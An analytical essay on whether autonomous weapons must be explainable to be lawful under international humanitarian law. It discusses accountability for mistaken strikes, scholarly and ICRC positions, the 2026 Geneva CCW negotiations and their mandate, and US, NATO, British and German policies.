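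Criminal convictions for mistaken strikes seem to be very rare. After a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime, saying they had not known the building was a hospital. After a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, nobody was punished. In *The Civilian Casualty Files* (2021), Azmat Khan of The New York Times reported on more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of alleged civilian harm from air strikes. None of the records she obtained showed a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action.

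People made the decisions in all these strikes, so calling for a human in the chain of command does little to guarantee accountability. The results do not prove that anyone escaped a deserved conviction, since honest mistakes are not war crimes. Published records also do not seem to include any conviction for a strike that an autonomous weapon carried out by itself.

Courts have convicted people for a mistaken attack when those people had no right under IHL to fight. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence of murdering the 298 people on Flight MH17. It held that mistaking the airliner for a military aircraft would not have excused them, because they had no such right. Soldiers of a regular army normally do, so the bus operator could not be convicted of murder in the same way.

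Payments are more common than convictions. In 1996, the United States, without admitting legal liability, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655. Armed forces also make smaller voluntary payments to victims. Such a payment could reach the bus passengers' families sooner than a judgment, but it would not require the state to disclose the test report or fix the classifier.

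## Must an autonomous weapon be explainable to be lawful?

No IHL treaty mentions explainability. The rules require attackers to verify targets, limit the effects of their weapons and forecast civilian harm, but they don't specify how attackers should learn enough about a weapon to do so. Lawyers broadly accept that a commander needs good grounds for expecting a weapon to behave lawfully, but they disagree about whether anyone can have such grounds when nobody can explain why the weapon picks the targets it does.

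Whether a weapon must be explainable to be lawful matters for weapons that use neural networks to recognise vehicles or people, and it became one of the harder questions in the Geneva talks of 2026. It hardly affects the Harpy, because engineers can read its signature library.

### How opacity could make an attack unlawful

Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, concede that IHL does not regulate opaque AI directly. They argue that armed forces want automation chiefly for speed and for weapons that can keep operating without a communications link. To achieve this, armed forces give AI harder tasks, such as classifying and ranking targets, in less orderly surroundings. Simple rules work poorly there, so designers turn to models that people cannot follow. Users are then less able to foresee what a weapon will do or explain what it did, and they need to do both to meet their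 duties during development, before an attack and after it.

Kwik and Van Engers classify environments by how much a machine can observe, how many other people and machines are acting there, and whether the scene changes while the machine is still processing it. An empty stretch of sea is easy on all three counts. In a market town, walls hide people, drivers react to the drone overhead, and a street can fill up while the software is processing its latest image.

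Testing is a limited substitute for explaining an opaque weapon. The environments that call for opaque models are also the ones that tests cover worst, because they contain so many combinations of conditions. Most of these combinations probably make no difference, but testers who cannot see how the model works will struggle to tell which ones do.

Kwik and Van Engers also warn against examining only the software that selects targets. An opaque navigation program could take a munition to a place where its classifier performs badly, and both programs may depend on the same image-recognition software. With networked weapons like those Sari describes on EJIL:Talk!, investigators might have to work out which machines took part in a strike before they could explain it.

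A readable program does not guarantee predictable behaviour either. Designers may add some randomness so that an enemy cannot learn to manipulate the weapon, and then even an engineer who understands every line of the code could not predict what the weapon will do next.

The article states its conclusion more strongly in the introduction than in the abstract. The abstract says that using fully opaque AI "could violate international law", while the introduction calls such AI inconsistent with states' obligations. The weaker claim is easier to defend. If an opaque network guided a munition over a stretch of sea that contained only enemy warships, all still fighting, nobody could explain why it chose one ship over another, but either choice would be lawful.

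The stronger claim also depends on what counts as fully opaque, which Kwik and Van Engers describe as offering no degree of interpretability. Engineers can apply tools such as LIME to almost any classifier to estimate roughly how much each input feature contributed to an output. If such estimates count as interpretability, the rule would exclude almost nothing. Otherwise, the rule needs a threshold, and Kwik and Van Engers leave states to find a proper balance between transparency and performance.

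### The ICRC's proposed ban

In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommends that states adopt a new rule prohibiting those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

A commander may be able to explain why a munition will destroy only military vehicles inside a fenced depot without knowing how its network recognises them. If "effects" refers to outcomes like this, a weapon can contain an opaque component as long as the limits around it make the outcome clear. The ICRC seems stricter when it argues that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature if users cannot explain its output, because an opaque network's output is hard to explain.

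A ban could stop a weapon before anyone fielded it, and so before its faults harmed civilians. The existing rules on indiscriminate attacks mostly apply to particular attacks, and the state that wants a weapon usually carries out its own legal review. A ban could also shift the burden of proof. Critics now have to show that a particular strike was unlawful, usually without seeing the logs. A well-drafted ban would instead require the state to show that it understood the weapon.

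The United States thinks existing law already covers the problem. A United Nations transcript of the debate on 2 September 2026 records it saying that it could work with the concepts of anticipating and limiting a weapon's effects, but not with a new prohibition that duplicated existing ones. It is largely right about weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated, because Article 51 already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit.

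The ICRC's proposed ban would make more difference to a weapon that behaves consistently although nobody can say why. Whether the ban covers such a weapon depends on what counts as understanding it "sufficiently". A state with 10,000 clean trials would say that it understands the weapon well enough, while an opponent could reply that nobody has explained any of the results. The ICRC's wording doesn't settle which is right.

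### Wood's case for reliability and training

Wood thinks both sides overrate explanations. In *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024), he argues that many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so the issue does not arise, and that most military systems with AI use fairly simple kinds that engineers can easily explain. For the remaining opaque systems, he thinks explanations mainly help the people who design and repair them, while the people who use them in the field need reliable equipment and long practice with it. He warns that a weapon that explains itself may seem less error-prone than it is, though he does not oppose research on explanations.

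The experimental evidence supports his claim about operators. Explanations have helped people mainly by making an answer quicker to check, and an operator with 15 seconds to stop an attack can check very little. But his claim that most military AI is simple is becoming less convincing, because forces now want drones that recognise vehicles by learned visual features.

Wood's division between designers and users also understates how much users depend on designers. An engineer may be the only person to see the explanation showing that a classifier relies on earth banks, but the crew will read the resulting warning in the manual to keep the weapon away from building sites. Even if Wood is right that operators seldom need explanations, an attack could still be lawful because of an explanation that only the engineer saw.

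His warning about false confidence is a good reason not to make explainability a legal condition by itself. A supplier could meet the condition by adding a display that highlights part of every image, whether or not that part influenced the result, while a thoroughly tested weapon without a display would not meet it. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to require that explanations be accurate, and testers would have to check them as carefully as they check the weapon.

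### Can knowing how a weapon behaves replace knowing why?

The disagreement is about whether a commander who knows how a weapon behaves also needs to know why. Suppose a munition uses a neural network to identify tanks in thermal images. Testers try it in winter on 300 tanks with their engines running and 300 parked tractors, and it makes no mistakes. The network may have learned the shape of a tank, or it may have learned that tanks are hot, since every tractor in the tests was cold.

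A commander needs to know which explanation is true to plan an attack at harvest time, when tractors will be working in the fields with hot engines, but not to plan one in the same winter conditions, with every tractor parked.

More winter tests would not help. The odds between the two explanations after the tests are

$$\frac{P(\text{heat}\mid\text{results})}{P(\text{shape}\mid\text{results})}=\frac{P(\text{heat})}{P(\text{shape})}\times\frac{P(\text{results}\mid\text{heat})}{P(\text{results}\mid\text{shape})}$$

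The first fraction on the right is the odds before the tests. The second compares how well each explanation predicted the results. Both predicted a perfect score in winter, so the second fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, whether the testers run 600 trials or 60,000.

A test on five tractors with warm engines would show whether the munition relies on heat or shape. Suppose it would attack each tractor with a probability of 90 per cent if it relied on heat, and 1 per cent if it relied on shape. Attacking none of the five would then be about 95,000 times more likely if it relied on shape (0.99^5 divided by 0.1^5). Once testers have this result, the harvest commander can rely on it without seeing inside the network.

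Testing a weapon's behaviour can therefore replace explaining it, but only if somebody thinks of the right test. Explanation tools are most useful for suggesting such tests. If a tool showed that the network was responding to the engine covers, testers would have a reason to test the network on warm tractors. They would still need to run that test, because the tool might be wrong.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that demanding explanations from an accurate AI can be a mistake, because medicine often relies on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody explained how it relieves pain until the 1970s. The comparison supports Wood's argument, but a trial record is a much weaker basis for trust in war. Unlike a drug, a weapon is used against an enemy who wants it to fail, and who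 could light fires beside decoys after learning that the munition looks for heat. Crews also often never learn what they hit, while doctors usually find out whether the patient recovered.

An explanation becomes more valuable after a mistake. If nobody can find out why a munition destroyed a tractor, the cautious response is to stop using it altogether. A commander who knew that it had misclassified a hot engine as a tank could keep using it in winter. Armed forces therefore lose more use of an opaque weapon, so they have reason to want explanations even if the law does not require them.

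Existing law seems to require good grounds for foreseeing a weapon's effects, however the attacker obtains them. A record of the weapon's behaviour can provide those grounds for a narrow task in surroundings that testers have covered well. In a crowded town that keeps changing, the record covers too little, and an attacker who also cannot explain the weapon may have no other grounds. Kwik and Van Engers's conclusion is persuasive in that setting, but it would be wrong to extend it to every opaque weapon in every setting.

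### How the Geneva drafts changed

The Geneva negotiators changed their minds several times about whether autonomous weapons must be explainable. Their draft, the "rolling text", was introduced by In den Bosch in 2024, and he kept revising it. An earlier version required effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The December version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), dropped this requirement and instead asked states to use testing and other steps to ensure that people understood the weapons' capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects.

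In den Bosch presented the changes on 28 January 2026 in an online consultation with observers, including civil society groups and states outside the convention (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). By July, In den Bosch had put the four terms back. Stop Killer Robots welcomed their return in September, calling them central to how people could keep meaningful control. The campaign asked for users to have an "adequate functional understanding" of a weapon, which is closer to knowing how it behaves than to knowing why.

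Over the summer, In den Bosch also proposed deleting "adequately", which he considered ambiguous, and requiring a weapon's effects, as well as its operation, to be predictable. Türkiye objected that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for a learning system or any other complex system. It asked for a qualifier, either "adequately", "sufficiently" or "to the extent feasible", and said that France, Norway and Singapore had made similar proposals.

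Türkiye was right that the sentence needed a qualifier, since no number of trials can show that a weapon never fails. But "adequately" lets each state decide how much predictability is enough. A better qualifier would tie the required predictability to the danger to civilians in the particular attack, much as Sari proposes for the certainty required about a target.

### Pakistan, Russia and the United States

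In the debate on 2 September, Pakistan made the most careful case for keeping all four terms. Another paragraph of the draft required people to judge, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether using it would comply with IHL. Pakistan argued that they could make this judgement only if they could anticipate the weapon's behaviour, which is predictability, and that the judgement would mean little unless the weapon behaved that way consistently, which is reliability. Later paragraphs dealt with individual accountability and effective investigation, and Pakistan said neither would be possible unless designers had built in traceability and explainability.

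In den Bosch repeated the argument in reply to Türkiye. Türkiye had said it was unsettled which individual would be responsible, and on what factual basis, when a weapon selects and engages a target by itself. He answered that the draft included terms such as traceability because of this difficulty.

Pakistan's reasoning is convincing for three of its terms but weaker for explainability, which Pakistan paired with traceability without saying what explainability adds. In the bus case, investigators could answer most questions of responsibility from records alone, and an explanation of the model would mainly help prevent the next strike. In den Bosch's answer has a similar limit, because a complete log can supply the facts Türkiye asked about but cannot change the state of mind that prosecutors must prove.

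Russia objected that the terms were undefined and said it did not understand how states would apply them. It offered to work on definitions, in the paragraph itself or separately, but said that without them it would have difficulty agreeing even to mention the terms. The United Arab Emirates supported predictability and reliability, but noted that the group had no agreed technical or legal definition of explainability or traceability. It did not want states to treat these two as absolute technical requirements.

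The objection has some merit, because "explainable" could mean that an engineer can account for a result after a month in a laboratory, or that a weapon gives its operator a reason within two seconds. A designer would need to know which was meant to build to the requirement. But IHL often uses terms that nobody has defined precisely, including "feasible" and "excessive", and states have kept them. Russia also opposes new restrictions on these weapons, so definitions alone might not have won its support.

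The United States told the group that IHL contains no "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system", and that the paragraph had to be connected to existing rules. It had serious concerns about the part containing the four terms, but was willing to work with some of those terms if the text explained how they related to distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Under its alternative wording, states would have been asked, "as appropriate", to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "can be understood and used in compliance with the IHL rules on attack". They would have done this through testing and evaluation, including simulations, to assess the weapon's reliability, which was the only one of the four terms that remained.

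The United States is right that no treaty article imposes a separate duty to understand a weapon. But a commander who doesn't know what a munition treats as a target cannot take the precautions that Article 57 requires, so the existing rules imply some duty to understand it. The United States appears to accept this in its wording. A separate duty would still differ in scope, because it would apply equally to a gun defending a ship in the open ocean and a drone over a town, and a state could break it without attacking anyone. A duty derived from the rules on attack becomes more demanding as the danger to civilians increases, which seems more sensible. However, it may arise only when somebody plans an attack, and by then the designers have already decided how much anyone will be able to understand.

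### What the group adopted

The group worked by consensus, so a single objector could block the report. The United States had warned that agreement that week depended on resolving its legal concerns. On 3 September, a day after the American proposal, In den Bosch circulated a revised draft that also used the words "can be understood". According to the United Nations transcript, he kept the disputed terms in that draft and added text clarifying what they meant and required in this context, which partly met Russia's objection.

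Several delegations treated the draft as the least they could accept. Switzerland called it a minimum basis and warned that any further deletion or dilution could endanger the whole package. Brazil also opposed wholesale deletions. France pointed out that the text was not a treaty and that states could refine parts of it later. Britain expected lawyers and engineers to keep working out the principles elsewhere.

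The group adopted its final report the next day, listed by UNODA as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. In den Bosch presented it to the preparatory meeting the following week. According to the United Nations transcript, he said its measures for reducing risk rested on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". He did not mention explainability, but he was summarising the report as chair, so the omission is not evidence that the group removed the term. The draft of 3 September is not a reliable guide to the final wording either, because Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

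The phrase "can be understood" leaves the main dispute open. A state that agrees with Wood can say a weapon meets the requirement once testers have mapped its behaviour, while one that shares the ICRC's view can reply that nobody understands a weapon whose choices they cannot explain. The phrase also does not specify who must be able to understand the effects, and an engineer with the source code can understand things that a commander cannot. The ambiguity probably helped the group reach consensus, but it offers little guidance to a legal reviewer assessing an opaque classifier.

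The report's legal weight is small in any case. Türkiye said, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, that references to human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct human control, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. By contrast, Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), regretted that the report did not reflect all the group's progress but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a new law.

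### The mandate of November 2026

The group had recommended that the Review Conference endorse its elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Most states wanted to go further. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) reports that a clear majority supported a proposal early in the conference week to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states backed a one-year deadline.

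Løvold favours a treaty and blames the two countries named in his title, but his account of how the wording changed is specific. By Thursday evening, delegations had put the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term that few people in the room seemed to understand, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text on the screen still referred to negotiating an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and both were gone by 3:30.

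States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that most states favoured a binding agreement, but countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

The mandate does not settle whether the instrument will be binding, or whether it will prohibit weapons that states cannot explain, require only that people can understand them, or add nothing to existing law. Removing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" does not rule out the ICRC's proposed ban, but its supporters can no longer cite the mandate as a promise to consider one. Because the work proceeds by consensus, any state can block a definition of explainability that would exclude its own weapons.

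### National and alliance policies

While the treaty talks continue, several governments and NATO have included the need for people to understand military AI in their own policies. The US Department of Defense issued the current version of Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. Britain published its policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* in 2022, followed in 2024 by JSP 936, its internal rules on dependable AI. Germany has mostly expressed its position through political statements and proposals in Geneva.

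| Policy | What it requires | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Controls that trained operators can readily understand, and technology that relevant staff can audit and explain | The Department of Defense |
| NATO principles | AI that is "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Nobody in law; allies have made a political commitment |
| British policy and JSP 936 | Appropriate understanding of systems and their outputs by the relevant people | The Ministry of Defence, through JSP 936 |
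| German statements | Human control over lethal weapons | Nobody in law |

The American directive comes closest to requiring explainability, but it refers to "relevant personnel", so an engineer may be able to explain something that the operator cannot. It also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the weapon must still undergo legal review.

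NATO treats "explainability and traceability" as a single principle. Its description refers to review methods, sources and procedures, and to checks by NATO or individual members. The principle therefore covers how people build and assess a system as much as why the system produced a particular output. A member could plausibly claim that a well-documented neural network meets the principle even if nobody can fully explain the network.

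Britain avoids the term "explainable" and makes "understanding" one of its principles. Its 2022 policy states that absolute transparency about how every AI system works is neither desirable nor practicable. It still expects designers to build systems so that people can understand them, which is more demanding than supplying a manual afterwards.

Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that were completely outside human control. That government has since left office, but Germany has joined France and other European states in Geneva in proposing to prohibit such weapons and regulate other lethal autonomous weapons. Control is a different test from explainability. An operator who can switch off an opaque munition at any time has some control over it, but without understanding how it selects targets, the operator probably won't know when to switch it off.

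The European Union's AI Act sets binding transparency requirements for high-risk civilian systems such as recruitment software. It excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not require military autonomous weapons to be explainable.

These policies could eventually influence customary law, but only if states followed them because they believed the law required it. That is unlikely soon, as the American position shows. The United States orders its own forces to field weapons that trained operators can understand, but it told the Geneva group that IHL contains no general duty to understand a weapon. These positions are consistent because the first is a directive to a department and the second is a view about international law. An American officer who ignores the directive may face discipline, but a foreign civilian injured as a result cannot rely on it to establish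 a violation of IHL.
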